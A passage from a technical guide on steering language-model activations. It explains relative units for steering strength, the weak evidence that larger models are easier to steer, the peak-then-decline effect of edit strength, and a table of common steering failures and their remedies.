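where d is the direction and c is the fraction. This is a sensible unit because, after normalisation, later layers mainly see how far the edit has turned the vector. If d is at right angles to h, the turn is the angle whose tangent is c. The raw vectors turned the activation by about 7 to 15 degrees, while c = 1 turns it by 45 degrees.

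Larger models appeared easier to steer when steering strength was measured in raw units, the layer was fixed and the measure of success was simple. Correcting any one of these choices removed the clear trend. With relative units, and with the layer and strength chosen on separate concepts, the effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling in model size (95 per cent confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73), so a moderate increase with size is possible but not established. The units were only part of the problem, but steering can't be compared across model sizes without comparable units.

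As the steering strength c increased, the effect rose to a peak and then fell, because strong edits damaged the model's output in general. Testing only one strength could therefore make a good direction look useless.

For a scalar quantity, the fraction c should be given alongside the size of the edit relative to the distance between the two value means. An edit of 5 per cent of the activation's length may barely change one quantity but cover the whole range of another. On a place code, we cannot work out from either figure how many values the edit has crossed, because the straight-line distance between two points on a circle is never more than its diameter.

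### Common failures and their signs

Several of these failures can occur together, so it is safest to record the model's full output at every step and repeat each edit with random vectors of the same length.

| Failure | Typical sign | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Straight path across a curve | The answer stays put, then jumps past the intermediate values | Swap value means or follow the curve |
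| Vector reused from another starting value | The same edit moves some values too little and others backwards | Calculate the difference from the current value |
| Too much strength | The effect rises and then falls, and unrelated tokens appear | Test a range of strengths relative to the activation's length |
| Edit in a layer that comes too late | The effect is clear in early layers and disappears later | Test every layer |
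| Other copies of the value remain | The original answer returns | Edit neighbouring tokens and layers consistently |
| Value means differ in other ways | Confidence, style or another quantity changes too | Take the means from matched prompts |
| Reading direction used for writing | A probe reports the new value but the answer stays the same | Use the difference between value means |
| Direction has no specific effect | Random directions change the answer as much | Estimate the direction again from more values |
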